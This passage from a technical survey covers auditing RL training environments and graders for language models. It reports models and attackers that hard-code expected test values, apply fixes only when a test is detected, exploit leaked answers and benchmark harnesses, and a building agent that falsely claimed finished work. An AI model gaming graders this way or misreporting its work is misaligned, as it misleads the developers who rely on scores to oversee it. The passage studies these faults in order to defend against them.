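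A score of 80.3% is still higher than either estimate should allow. To solve 587 tasks, even a model that solved everything else would have to pass 26 of the 170 suspect tasks, or 36 of the 180. A model that solved 90% of everything else would have to pass about half of the suspect tasks. Copied or remembered solutions could account for this, and so could good guesses about vague instructions. The reviewers may also have called some tasks broken that a careful programmer could solve by studying the surrounding code. To tell these explanations apart, a developer would have to read the passing attempts on the suspect tasks and see where the unstated details came from.

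The audit may also have missed many lax tests. Its first filter used model attempts and traces of failures, but a lax test produces passes, which attract less attention. The engineers were more than twice as likely as the AI agents to name lax tests as a task's main fault.

After this audit, OpenAI withdrew its February recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, reports that the maintainers of a second version repaired or retired 480 of the 731 tasks. This took 404 hours of engineers' time, or about 50 minutes per task. The 480 tasks make up 66% of the benchmark, but not all of them were necessarily broken, because maintainers may also improve tasks that already worked. In a sample of 100 tasks from the new version, Rajan found 23 that still accepted a wrong patch.

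### A plateau that the optimiser caused

Training can plateau because of how the policy is updated, even when the environment is sound. *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* (Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues, 2026) studies plateaus of this kind. PPO collects a batch of experience from many parallel copies of an environment, updates the policy several times on that batch, and then collects a new one. Because each batch is only a sample, it gives a noisy estimate of which changes would help. If the policy changes too much between batches, it keeps overshooting the improvement.

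The researchers demonstrated this with simulated robots that had to learn to move in 512 different bodies. With weak limits on how far the policy could change, the success rate stopped rising at a poor level, even though the calculated updates were large and the policy's behaviour changed a lot from one batch to the next. If a policy had stopped improving because every advantage was zero, the reward would also be flat, but the policy would barely change.

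The decisive experiment started from a saved policy that had already reached the plateau. When the researchers tightened the limit on changes, the policy immediately began improving again and eventually did as well as one trained under the tighter limit from the start. Loosening the limit on a good policy lowered its performance to the plateau. The tasks and the reward stayed the same throughout, so neither could have caused the difference. Adjusting the learning rate didn't solve the problem, so a developer who had tried only that might have wrongly ruled out the optimiser as the cause.

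Running more copies of the environment helps by making each batch less noisy and reducing how far the policy moves relative to the amount of experience. Beukman and colleagues tried this in Kinetix, a collection of randomly generated physics puzzles. In the standard set-up, with about 2,000 copies, the policy stopped improving before ten billion steps and then got slightly worse. With more than a million copies on 128 graphics processors, it kept improving up to a trillion steps.

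The Kinetix result is less clear-cut than the robot result because the researchers also changed the learning rate and the size of the batches within each update. Nearly every copy also runs a different puzzle, so the policy trained on more variety at once. All their experiments gave frequent feedback on partial progress, whereas most graders in language model training score only the finished attempt. Beukman and colleagues leave such sparse rewards to future work.

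If smaller steps or larger batches fix the problem, the grader could still be faulty. These changes would also help a policy learn from a grader that makes random errors, though not from one that makes systematic errors.

### What to look for in the logs

Most of the evidence in the diagnostic table requires an extra experiment, but a training run also leaves detailed records. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, describe how they used such records while training a 120-billion-parameter model to work in teams of up to nine agents. The training covered 147 environments, including software projects, forecasting and scientific tasks. Every one to three days the researchers examined between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions, looking at each tool result, error and reason for stopping. They ran four kinds of check:

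- They looked for results that should be impossible in any environment, such as two final grades for one session, a result after the session had ended, or a reward that wasn't a finite number.
- They measured how many sessions each environment lost to crashes and other technical failures.
- They searched commands and outputs for traces of cheating or leaks. These included attempts to read the grader's files, look up later versions of the code, or download the project from a public site, as well as feedback that resembled the reference answer.
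- They looked for clusters of sessions with exactly the same score, and rebuilt the work from each environment's three best sessions to see what it actually did.

They confirmed every finding in the raw logs before acting on it.

When many sessions end with the same score, it usually means that a constant answer earns that score. In one environment, agents had to write a program that runs WebAssembly, a low-level code format. A program that printed "error" for every input earned 28.74 points, three-quarters of what the best honest program earned, and 53 of the 225 sessions finished with exactly that score. Honest programs of limited quality would be unlikely to match to two decimal places, but on a chart of average reward the cluster could be mistaken for a limit on the model's ability.

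Inspecting the best sessions revealed a similar fault in a graphics task, where 93% of the visible tests of one function expected it to fail. The three highest scores, between 0.71 and 0.76, came mostly from drivers whose version of that function always failed, while the best honest driver scored 0.37.

Researchers can learn more from traces of cheating by comparing the scores of sessions with and without them. In one audit of a coding environment, 24 of 66 sessions had downloaded the project or its fix from GitHub. Those sessions averaged 0.58, and the others averaged 0.05. The sessions with downloads account for most of the overall average of about 0.24, which on its own would suggest that the policy was making progress on hard tasks.

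Zarov and colleagues made 305 fixes in 114 environment repositories. For each kind of fix, the table shows how many repositories needed it and how the fault would probably affect observed reward.

| Fault | Repositories | Probable effect on observed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answers or test details leaked to the agent | 60 | Too high |
| Failures that ended sessions | 49 | Too low, or missing data |
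| Wrong grading or impossible tasks | 34 | Either way |
| Honest work blocked, or results hidden | 23 | Too low |
| Constant answers that earned much of the score | 16 | Too high, with clusters |
| Judging models that timed out or gave no verdict | 11 | Too low, or missing data |

The counts depend on what the researchers searched for, and the researchers didn't measure how much each fix improved learning. But the counts do show how often faults in opposite directions occur in one collection. Two such faults can cancel out in the average reward, so a steady curve across many environments may hide both.

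Technical failures do most damage when the environment records them as a zero. A developer can drop or repeat a session that crashed, but training treats a false zero as a real failure. Zarov and colleagues point out that these zeros correlate with the agent's behaviour. For example, if a server runs out of memory whenever an agent tests its work thoroughly, the policy learns to test less, and the resulting decline looks like a fault in the optimiser or the model.

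Logs can also contain signs that the policy itself is breaking down. Washbourne and colleagues tracked the share of rare tokens, which often rose before other signs of trouble appeared. They also compressed the text of each attempt in pieces, because repetitive text compresses unusually well, and gave zero reward to any attempt in which a piece shrank to less than 5% of its original size, even if the final answer was right. This rule deliberately introduces a false negative, but a policy can easily avoid it.

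## Checks to run before training

Submitting one program that prints "error" for every input would have exposed the fault in the WebAssembly environment before training began. Developers can find many defects by giving the grader work whose correct score they already know. The checks below are ordered roughly from cheapest to most expensive, so that developers can remove most broken tasks before paying for attempts by a strong model.

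| Check | What goes in | Required result | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | A known correct answer | Full marks | Missing software, graders that reject the intended answer | Graders that reject other correct answers, errors that the reference and grader share |
| Starting state | The untouched environment | Zero | Tasks that are already complete, graders that pass everything | Graders that accept wrong work |
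| Null policy | An agent that does nothing, or gives a fixed or random answer | Zero, or the bottom of the scale | Credit for empty work | Exploits that take some effort |
| Keyword rule | A short program that matches words in the prompt | Little more than the null policy | Answers that leak into the prompt | Shortcuts that nobody wrote a rule for |
| Repeated runs | The submissions above, several times, under training conditions | The same score every time | Unreliable tests, dependence on memory or network access | Graders that are wrong every time |
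| Capable solver | Several attempts by a strong model, for someone to read | Honest passes, and failures that are the solver's own fault | Missing information, overly strict tests, some shared errors | Faults that the solver never runs into |

### The reference solution and the starting state

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes how the team built training environments for a family of open models. Its coding tasks came from accepted pull requests, which are changes that programmers proposed to a software project and the project adopted. Each pull request supplied the original code and a reference solution, the change itself. A language model wrote the instruction, and a coding agent built the sandbox and the grader. The team accepted an environment only if the grader failed the original code and passed the code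 with the change applied, a requirement known as fail-to-pass.

Fail-to-pass combines the first two checks, but it tests the grader on only two inputs. Any rule that can tell those inputs apart passes, even one unrelated to the task. In early runs, the agent often wrote such graders. Some checked only that the patch's files existed, and others searched for text from the reference change. A grader that checks for a file gives the right verdict both times, because the file is missing before the change and present after it. But it would reject a correct solution that used another file name and accept an empty file with the expected name.

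The team added pattern checks for such scripts, but the agent got around them with inline scripts and custom commands. A second language model now reads each grader's code and execution record. It checks that the grader calls a recognised test runner, that the verdict comes from real assertions, and that the results differ between the original and changed code.

The reference solution also needs to run under the conditions the policy will face. *Sandman* (2026), which describes a service for running training environments, reports tests of the reference patches for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The results were stable for 481 tasks, but depended on network access for 11 and on processor settings for four. In SWE-Gym, another collection of coding tasks, 22 tasks from one library ran out of memory at 8 GiB but passed at 16 GiB. A developer who checked these tasks on a large workstation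 and then trained in small containers would not notice that they were impossible to pass in training.

A correct reference solution can fail because the grader is faulty. In *LEGO-RL* (2026), about 2.5% of the inspected coding tasks had graders that applied the reference patch incorrectly. A grader that passes the reference solution may still reject correct answers in other formats that a policy might use. The audit in *TRON* (2026), a collection of visual reasoning environments, therefore submits correct answers in the various formats that the grader should accept.

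Scoring the reference answer is a quick way to test the reward ceiling of a grader that gives partial credit. *BIABench* (2026), a benchmark of biological image analysis, runs the true answers through its grader and gets about 1.0 on every task that has an answer file. The same check would have revealed the conflict between the coverage and brevity rewards in the research-summary grader before training, because its reference would have scored only 0.8.

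### Null policies and keyword rules

Running a null policy through the same steps as a real attempt can reveal credit for doing nothing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that returned immediately scored 38% on the airline tasks of τ-bench, a customer service benchmark, and 6% on its retail tasks. The grader checks the final state of a database and sometimes looks for required text in the reply. If a customer asks to cancel a non-refundable ticket, the database should stay unchanged, so an agent gets credit without checking the ticket or telling the customer anything. Such tasks are worth keeping because agents need to learn when to refuse, but the grader should also check the reply.

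The null policy can even win. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes an agent that converts code from an Oracle database to PostgreSQL. One measure compared the output of the old and new code, and counted two empty outputs as a perfect match. The original code produced no output in 11 of the first 20 cases, and an empty conversion beat the real agent on every headline measure published up to then. The remedy was a rule that a measure f may serve as a headline only if

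f(null agent) + ε ≤ f(reference agent), with ε > 0

With a tiny ε, this rule would allow a measure that gives 0.60 to an empty answer and 0.61 to a good agent, so a developer needs to check the size of the gap as well as its sign. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) has a similarly weak rule. It requires a dummy submission to fall short of the highest of several thresholds, so the dummy could still clear all the others.

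In a game, random moves are a stronger null policy than doing nothing. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a benchmark of interactive puzzles, requires that random play solve no level within 50,000 steps, and only tutorial levels within a million. The K2 Team checks its science tasks by submitting empty, malformed, truncated, wrong and partly correct answers, all of which must score 0.

Scoring a keyword rule may reveal that the prompt contains the solution, which scoring a blank answer can't do. *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Sagtani and Garg, 2026) describes gpu-train-debug, a set of 1,877 computer-generated tasks about faulty model-training jobs. The solver reads settings and log excerpts, then returns fault codes, calculated quantities and corrected settings, each of which can earn partial credit. On an early version, a keyword rule scored a perfect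 1.000 because the prompt's metadata leaked the answers. After repairs, the same rule scored 0.296.

Sagtani and Garg wanted a mid-tier model to score between 0.60 and 0.75, so that the tasks would be neither too easy nor impossible. The model gpt-4.1-mini scored 0.676, which is 54% of the way from the keyword rule's score to full marks. Before training, the much smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 0.309 on the hard tasks. If the keyword rule does about as well on those tasks as it does overall, Qwen's score is almost no evidence that the model can diagnose faults.

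An average within the target range also doesn't guarantee a training signal. If a model always solved 68% of tasks and never solved the rest, its average would be 0.68, but all its attempts at each task would get the same score. Something similar happened after training on 1,200 worked examples raised Qwen's score on the hard tasks to 0.828. The next 60 steps of GRPO moved it only to 0.830. On 95 of the 160 hard tasks where the model still lost points, its three attempts all got the same score. Sagtani and Garg acknowledge that they chose the range without considering what the model would still have to learn after the examples, and they recommend tasks on which a model's errors vary between attempts.

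### Repeated runs

A reference solution that passes once may fail the next time. *Sandman* requires two consistent runs, *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) requires three, Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) requires five for its command-line tasks, and *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) requires eight. The table shows how often an unreliable task would pass these checks.

| Runs required | Task that fails 10% of runs | Task that fails 30% of runs |
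|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 49% |
| 3 | 73% | 34% |
| 5 | 59% | 17% |
| 8 | 43% | 6% |

Even eight runs miss many of the milder cases. Random failures at that rate mostly just slow learning down, but identical reruns also often miss failures that depend on how the policy works.

Changing the conditions between runs of the reference reveals more unreliable tasks than repeating it under the same conditions. Among the 2,401 SWE-Gym tasks that *Sandman* covers, repeated runs under the same conditions disagreed on 7, while changing the conditions altered the result on 115. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* varies the random seed and test order between runs, and discards 6.8% of SWE-Gym tasks and 9.4% of those in SWE-rebench, a similar collection. Many of the discarded SWE-Gym tests depended on time zones or on the arbitrary order in which Python listed the members of a set.

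Checks run in fresh containers also miss environments that don't fully reset, where a policy gets reward or blame for what happened in an earlier attempt. Auriel W warns of this fault in *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)*. If training will reuse containers, the developer has to rerun the checks in reused containers to catch it. Auriel W, who has worked on reinforcement learning for Google's Gemini models, also suggests fixing the environment first whenever it causes more than 5% of attempts to fail, a threshold based on experience rather than an experiment.

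### A capable solver

Reflection calls reference checks "necessary but not sufficient", because a reference solution may not follow the route an agent would take. For example, a reference script that copies a finished program into place can pass even if the compiler an agent would need is missing. The next check is to have a strong model attempt the task and to read what it did.

The K2 Team ran a solver in each coding environment that had passed the fail-to-pass check, and a judging model then checked the attempt for 18 failure patterns. These included software that never starts, a missing package and tests that never run. The judge scored the environment on five dimensions, and could lower a score only after identifying a matching pattern. If the instruction and the grader conflicted, the system corrected the grader or rewrote the instruction, and kept a rewritten instruction only if a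 new attempt scored higher. About 64,000 environments passed validation, and the team trained on the 38,000 with high ratings. The judge can make mistakes, so the other 26,000 weren't necessarily defective.

Failed attempts need the closest reading. *Good Benchmarks* (2026), a guide to writing tasks, recommends running attempts in batches of five and looking for what the failures have in common. The developer then checks whether this is what the task was meant to make difficult. If a task is meant to test statistics but every attempt fails while installing a library, the failures don't show whether the model can do statistics.

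Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*, examined 125 command-line tasks that no model had passed honestly.

| Finding | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Reference passes, and the evidence shows no disqualifying fault | 78 |
| Reference fails | 14 |
| Technical failures caused at least half of the failed attempts | 8 |
| Only an exploit can pass | 4 |
| Too little evidence to decide | 21 |

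On one task, all 18 attempts ended in technical failures before any real work began. On another, all 33 attempts failed, typically after long efforts, although the reference passed. A leaderboard would show 0% for both. The 78 tasks in the first row may not be sound either, because 53 of them had only one recorded run of the reference.

### Errors that the reference and the grader share

A reference solution that passes the grader proves little if both contain the same mistake. The K2 Team found this problem in its "task factory", which turned science questions from Stack Exchange and research papers into 9,220 tasks. After the basic checks, an open model attempted each task four times. Shared mistakes, which the team calls "concordant bugs", were the leading cause of zero scores that wrongly made a task look hard.

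Suppose a task asks for the larger solution of x² − 5x + 3 = 0, which is (5 + √13)/2, or about 4.30. The task's author makes a sign error in the reference solution and gets (5 + √37)/2, or about 5.54. If the grader uses the same code to calculate the expected answer, the reference always passes and the null policy always fails, but correct solutions also fail.

The team checks the expected answer by substituting it back into the original problem. In this example, x = 5.54 makes the left side of the equation 6 instead of 0. The team also does not let the reference and the grader share code that derives the answer, though two separate programs can still contain the same wrong formula.

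Identical answers from a solver that are all marked wrong are a reason to run this check, but the grader may still be right. On one materials science task, all four attempts converted GPa⁻¹ to TPa⁻¹ by dividing by 1,000 instead of multiplying. The grader was right, and the task was hard for that model.

Substitution works only when the problem states a condition that the answer must meet. It wouldn't help with a request to add a feature to a program. *ProgAgent* (2026) describes a broader check for tasks in which an agent combines several tools. A separate agent writes and runs its own solution, then looks for inconsistencies between the instruction, the tools and the grader. This can catch errors that substitution can't, but if the agent runs on the same model that wrote the task, it may repeat the mistake.

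### Filtering by solve rate

Many developers use a solver's pass rate to choose tasks automatically. *ProgAgent* keeps only tasks with a pass rate above 0% and below 80%, which removed 35 of 250 candidates. Reflection discards command-line tasks that a strong model never solves in a fixed number of attempts, though it acknowledges that repeated failure doesn't prove a task is defective. These filters are useful because they remove many of the tasks on which all attempts would get the same score.

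However, using a pass rate to test whether tasks are sound can favour the wrong ones. Suppose a developer has 1,000 candidate tasks and keeps those that a solver passes at least once in four attempts.

| Kind of task | Candidates | Pass rate | Expected number kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, moderately hard | 400 | 40% | 348 |
| Sound, very hard | 300 | 5% | 56 |
| Exploitable | 100 | 40% | 87 |
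| Impossible | 200 | 0% | 0 |

The filter removes every impossible task but also four-fifths of the very hard ones, and the exploitable share of the remaining tasks rises from 10% to 18%. An upper limit on the pass rate would remove tasks with exploits that nearly always work, but not tasks with exploits that the solver finds 40% of the time.

Among the submissions that reviewers rejected from the benchmark studied by Lue Chee Lip and colleagues, tasks with exploitable graders had an average pass rate of 41%, compared with 17% for ambiguous tasks and 18% for broken or unpredictable ones. All three averages are within the range that many filters keep. These figures are approximate because a language model assigned the reasons for rejection in a single pass. But Rajan also found a higher pass rate on exploitable tasks, 63.5% compared with 25.7% for the rest of a sample.

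Chance also affects which hard tasks are lost. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent failed 83 of 128 tasks in all eight of its runs. Two modified versions of the agent solved 7 of those 83 at least once in eight further runs per task. The paper attributes these successes to luck rather than to the modifications, so a filter based on the first eight runs would have discarded tasks that the original agent could sometimes solve.

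A developer can avoid much of this loss by setting unsolved tasks aside for a stronger solver instead of deleting them. To find exploitable tasks, someone has to read the passing attempts as well as the failed ones, or run an attacker that searches for exploits.

The range can also test whether a task exercises the intended skill. For some of its search questions, the K2 Team required that a strong model fail all eight attempts without a search tool and that an agent with the tool succeed at least once in eight. The first condition removes questions the model can answer from memory, which a pass rate measured only with the tool would not identify.

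### Audits during construction

The checks so far examine finished tasks. In *Gym-Anything*, Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck (2026) used agents to build environments for 200 software applications, from image editors to hospital systems, and to audit them during construction. One agent installs the software, loads realistic data and collects evidence that everything works, such as screenshots and logs. A second agent compares this evidence with a checklist, inspects the scripts and, if necessary, runs the environment. The first agent then fixes the problems the second reports, and the cycle repeats.

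The evidence matters because the building agent often claimed to have finished when it had left software at a set-up screen, used placeholder data or never run the result. In a test on ten applications, a model auditing its own work found all the critical faults, but a different model found an average of 2.1 further issues per environment, mostly minor or moderate. In one laboratory system, the first model accepted its own patient data as realistic. The second model read the script and found hardcoded values under comments attributing them to the World Health Organization and a US health agency.

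For each application, an expensive agent wrote about 5 tasks and tried them in the running software. A cheaper model then used these as examples to write about 75 more. A vision model compared each task's opening screen with its instruction, and judged the starting state suitable for 88.9% of tasks written from examples and 55.2% of tasks written without them. This check catches a missing file or the wrong screen, but it doesn't show that anyone can finish the task or that the grader would recognise a correct result.

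The second gap is serious when a model writes the graders. On 60 attempts, model-written grading scripts agreed with human judges only 43.3% of the time, mainly because the scripts couldn't read the file formats the software produced. Running a reference solution would have exposed many of these failures. Aggarwal and colleagues used a vision model with a checklist and the known answers instead of scripts, and it agreed with the human judges 93.3% of the time.

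### Reading the results for one task

Suppose a developer writes a task that asks for the equal monthly payment, to the nearest euro, that repays a loan of €10,000 in 24 months at an effective annual rate of 12%. The agent has to write the payment to a file. The checks give these results:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Reference solution, 5 runs | 5 passes |
| Starting state, 5 runs | 0 passes |
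| Null policy, 5 runs | 0 passes |
| Rule that copies the first number in the instruction | Fails |
| Capable solver, 8 attempts | 2 passes |

Most filters keep tasks with a 25% pass rate, so an automatic system would probably accept this one and label it hard. But the developer reads the attempts and finds that all six failures have the answer 468 and both passes have 471.

An effective annual rate of 12% already includes interest on interest, so the monthly rate is 1.12^(1/12) − 1, or 0.949%. The six failed attempts used this rate. The two passing attempts divided 12% by 12 and used 1%, as did the reference and the grader.

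The six matching answers could share a mistake, so the developer checks both payments by calculating the loan balance after 24 of each. At 0.949% a month, payments of €468 bring the balance to within €4 of zero, while payments of €471 overpay by about €84. The grader has therefore rejected six correct answers and accepted two wrong ones. In training, GRPO would have given each wrong answer an advantage of +1.73 and each correct one −0.58.

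The developer corrects the reference and the grader, reruns the checks and grades the saved attempts again. Five of the six correct attempts now pass. The sixth has the answer "468.00", which the grader rejects because it compares text, so the developer changes the grader to compare numbers. This brings the pass rate to 75%, so the supposedly hard task is fairly easy for this solver. A policy could still learn to write 468 without calculating anything, so the developer generates versions with other amounts, rates and repayment periods, and runs the checks on those too.

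## Adversarial audits of graders and their repair

A grader may accept wrong answers that routine checks never try. An adversarial audit searches for these answers. An attacker model proposes submissions that might pass without doing the task, the grader scores them, and the auditor decides whether each one that passes is wrong.

### From a passing attempt to an exploit

That last decision can be difficult. Suppose an attacker writes three patches for the date-sorting function, and all three pass the tests. The first returns stored answers for the tested lists, the second uses a different sorting algorithm from the reference solution, and the third puts equal dates in a different order. Comparing the code with the reference would flag all three. Running each patch and the reference on new lists would clear the second, because its results are the same. The first and third would give different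 results, but only the first is an exploit, unless the owner cares about the order of equal dates.

Rajan published an audit of coding tasks in June 2026 and revised it in November. The main sample was 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and the audit had four steps:

1. The attacker reads the bug report, the tests that a fix has to pass and the first 30 lines of the reference patch, labelled as the fix it must not submit. It proposes up to three patches.
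2. The benchmark's own grader runs the patches in which the attacker is fairly confident.
3. A program discards passing patches whose changes are the same as the reference's, apart from formatting and comments.
4. Another model writes a script that calls the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs and marks those that the bug report describes. The script runs twice on the reference, to exclude inputs with unstable results, and once on each remaining patch.

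A task counts as hackable if a passing patch behaves differently from the reference on at least one of these inputs. Some exploits hard-coded the values the tests expected, and others applied the fix only when they detected a test.

The study needed to compare passing patches with the reference fix because an attacker can pass by writing the correct fix. When Rajan hid the reference lines from a newer attacker, 28 of its 91 passing patches over three runs (31%) were the reference fix, compared with 4% when the lines were visible. For a small bug, the shortest passing patch is often the correct one, and the attacker may also have memorised the fix. The June version of the study lacked this check and reported that 14 of the 49 tasks (28.6%) were hackable, but on three of those 14, the only passing patch was the correct fix.

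### Why the rate depends on the attacker

The results for the same 49 tasks varied widely.

| Attacker | Different from the reference on any input | Different on an input in the bug report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, shown part of the reference | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, shown part of the reference | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, not shown the reference | 32.0% | 10.2% |

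The figures for Sonnet 5.5 are averages over three runs. The tests never changed, so a hackability rate depends on the attacker as well as the tests. If a share h of tasks have an exploit and the attacker finds one on such a task with probability q, the measured rate is h × q. A rate of 22.4% could mean that the attacker found every exploit, or that every task had one and the attacker found fewer than a quarter of them. Even the stronger attacker missed some exploits in each run. With the reference visible, its three runs flagged 28, 29 and 28 tasks, but together they flagged 35 different tasks (71% of the sample).

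A policy in training is also an attacker. It has no access to the reference, so the 32.0% figure is closest to its situation, but it may make far more attempts. A published rate is therefore hard to interpret unless it is reported with the attacker, the information available to it, the number of attempts and the definition of a wrong patch.

The sample also limits how well the rates generalize to the whole benchmark. Rajan took the first tasks in the dataset's order, which came from 2 of its 12 software projects. Even if the sample had been random, the 95% confidence interval for the 22.4% rate would run from about 13% to 36%. A patch that differs from the reference may also be a valid alternative. The rate for Claude Sonnet 4 was 16.3% when counting only patches that looked like hacks when read.

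Rajan looked for independent support by comparing pass rates on exploitable tasks and other tasks. Across 134 models and agents, the pass rate on tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could hack was 28.6 points higher than on other tasks of the same rated difficulty. But the gap was almost as large, at 27.1 points, for tasks that the attacker had passed by any means, including with a correct fix, so most of the gap may be because those tasks are easier to pass. After pooling the three attacker runs, Rajan still found some evidence of an extra effect from weak tests, which he calls "real but modest".

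### Wrong fixes in training data

Rajan also audited existing training data. SWE-smith, a project that generates coding tasks, released 5,016 records of attempts that its developers used to train the model SWE-agent-LM-32B. The developers had kept each attempt because its patch passed the tests. Rajan took one attempt per task from 12 software projects, excluding patches identical to the reference, and obtained results for 873 attempts.

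| Finding | Attempts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Behaved differently from the reference on some input | 530 | 60.7% |
| Differed on a case that the issue described | 169 | 19.4% |
| Judged wrong by a model that reviewed those 169 | 60 | 6.9% |

The reviewing model classified 91 of the 169 differences as harmless, such as a change in formatting, and 60 as wrong fixes, and left 18 undecided. A second model classified 56 of those 60 as wrong, along with 32 others. The rate of wrong fixes is therefore 6.4% if both models must agree and 10.5% if either is enough. No person labelled these cases. In 15 of the harmless cases, the patch followed the issue more closely than the reference did, so the reference isn't a perfect standard either.

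In two other collections, the same method gave rates of 5.4% and 2.3%. The tests therefore rewarded some wrong work, but Rajan doesn't claim that this harmed the resulting models. The experiments on training with faulty graders suggest that the harm depends on whether a model can pass many tasks with one habit.

### The environment quality score

To choose which tasks to repair, Rajan computed an environment quality score:

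EQS = 0.35V + 0.30(1 − H) + 0.20F₁ + 0.15D

- V measures how well the tests separate right from wrong patches.
- H is the share of attempted exploits that pass.
- F₁ measures how closely a language model judge agrees with the results of running the code.
- D estimates how much models can learn from the task.

Tasks above 0.70 are kept, those from 0.40 to 0.70 go to repair, and those below 0.40 are dropped.

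Suppose a task has V = 0.8, H = 0.5, F₁ = 0.7 and D = 0.6. It scores 0.28 + 0.15 + 0.14 + 0.09 = 0.66 and goes to repair. If F₁ alone rises to 0.95, the score becomes 0.71 and the task is kept, although half of the attempted exploits still pass. F₁ can rise this way without any change to the task if someone installs a better judge. If the other three components were perfect, a task could be kept with 95% of exploits passing, at a score of 0.715. In practice V would probably be low for such a task, but requiring H to be 0 before a task is kept would rule this out.

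Rajan describes the weights as a fixed prior and uses the score only to select tasks for repair. Even for that purpose, the score missed some hackable tasks. Of the 50 tasks scored, 38 were above 0.70, 11 went to repair and one was below 0.40. Eleven tasks were hackable, but only 8 of them went to repair. At most one of the other three could be the task below 0.40, so at least two must have scored above 0.70.

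A higher score does not reliably show that a repair has worked. In one run of the repair program, the scores of 10 of the 11 tasks rose above 0.70, and the average rose from 0.570 to 0.816. But when Rajan ran the new tests against the exploits, only 1 of the 8 hackable tasks had been repaired.

### Checking a repair by running it

Rajan's repairs consisted of extra tests. Running a new test on the reference and on the exploit has four possible outcomes.

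| Reference | Exploit | Effect of adding the test |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Fails | Blocks the exploit |
| Passes | Passes | Leaves the exploit open |
| Fails | Fails | Blocks the exploit and the correct fix |
| Fails | Passes | Blocks the correct fix and leaves the exploit open |

In one run, a language model wrote 111 repair tests. Of the 105 that gave a clear result on the reference, 65 (61.9%) failed. Rajan examined a small sample of the failures and found ordinary programming mistakes, such as importing a module from the wrong place or asserting the opposite of what the documentation says. Adding such a test would make a sound task impossible, so Rajan's program discards any test that fails on the reference.

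A second model then judged whether each surviving test would block its exploit. Of its positive verdicts, 42 could be checked by running the tests, and 26 of those were correct. In the other 16 cases, both the reference and the exploit passed the test. Without the reference check, the judge rated 7 of the 8 hackable tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one repair.

Rajan's own scripts also contained two errors that produced no warning. Three of the four repair runs targeted the wrong versions of nearly all the exploits, so their low success rates are weak evidence about the method. Another script skipped any part of a patch it couldn't apply and ran the tests anyway. After correcting these errors, Rajan extended the audit of SWE-smith's data to 324 wrong fixes. For 290 of them, Rajan obtained a test that passes on the reference and fails on the wrong fix.

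### Attack and repair in rounds

A test that satisfies both conditions can still reject other correct solutions or leave other exploits open. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems with three models. A hacker looks for an exploit, a fixer changes the grader to block it, and a solver attempts the task honestly. The change stays only if the solver passes. The cycle repeats until the hacker fails three times in a row or the budget runs out.

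The researchers first measured how common exploits were by having three frontier models attack 1,968 command-line tasks from five benchmarks without seeing the graders' code. The models succeeded on 323 tasks, or 16%. A language model judge separated exploits from honest solutions. The researchers read the attempts for 49 of the flagged tasks and found that the judge had made no mistakes, which is consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 6%. They didn't report a similar check of the attempts the judge had called honest.

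An experiment on KernelBench, a benchmark for writing fast programs for graphics processors, accidentally showed why the solver matters. To save time, the researchers replaced the solver with the reference solution. The reference doesn't load custom code in the standard way, so it still passed when the fixer blocked that method for everyone. The table shows the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model that took no part in the repairs.

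| Grader | Attacks that passed | Honest attempts that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 76% | 98% |
| After the last round | 0% | 0% |
| After relaxing two over-strict defences | 0% | 98% |

Judged by attack rate alone, the second and third graders would have seemed equally good. The rate was even more misleading for an intermediate version. It stopped all of these attacks, but 61% succeeded once the researchers relaxed it enough to accept honest work. Researchers therefore need to attack a repaired grader again whenever they loosen it.

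Meeting the loop's stopping rule is also weak evidence that a grader is safe. In one variant, the hacker couldn't read the grader's code and repairs weren't shared across tasks. The hacker ran out of exploits after two rounds, yet Claude Opus 4.7 still succeeded in 61% of its attacks, the same rate as against the original grader. With code access and shared repairs, the loop stopped all the attacks by the two stronger models, even though it used only the small model Gemini 3 Flash.

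The repairs helped less on Terminal Bench, whose tasks have less in common. Over 77 tasks, the success rate fell from 39% to 17% for unaided attacks and from 50% to 39% for attacks based on published exploits. The pass rate of honest attempts also fell, from 76.1% to 65.2%. If all the lost passes were correct work, the repaired graders reject about one in seven correct attempts that used to pass, which lowers the reward ceiling.

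Some tasks can't be repaired this way. In one, the agent must delete a file by overwriting it several times, but inside the container this leaves the same visible result as an ordinary deletion, so no test run there can distinguish the two.

The later *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) moves the grader out of the agent's reach before the rounds begin, so the hacker can read it but not edit it. A judge keeps honest solutions from being passed to the fixer as exploits. Rajan reports that the method cut Claude Opus 5's attack success rate on Terminal-Bench from 69.9% to 12.1%.

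### Faults that every task shares

An auditor can look for a fault in the system that grades all of a benchmark's tasks, rather than attacking the tasks one at a time. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces BenchJack, which uses a coding agent to do this. The agent studies how a benchmark runs and scores attempts, checks the design for eight known kinds of flaw, and writes an exploit that has to work through the benchmark's official entry point. The exploit may use only information and actions that a model would have during a normal evaluation.

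BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks and reached near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving a single task. The eight kinds of flaw include answers left where the agent can read them, graders that run the agent's code with too few safeguards, judging models that follow instructions hidden in an answer, and checks that look only for certain words. The most damaging flaws let the agent change the environment the grader runs in or the results it reads.

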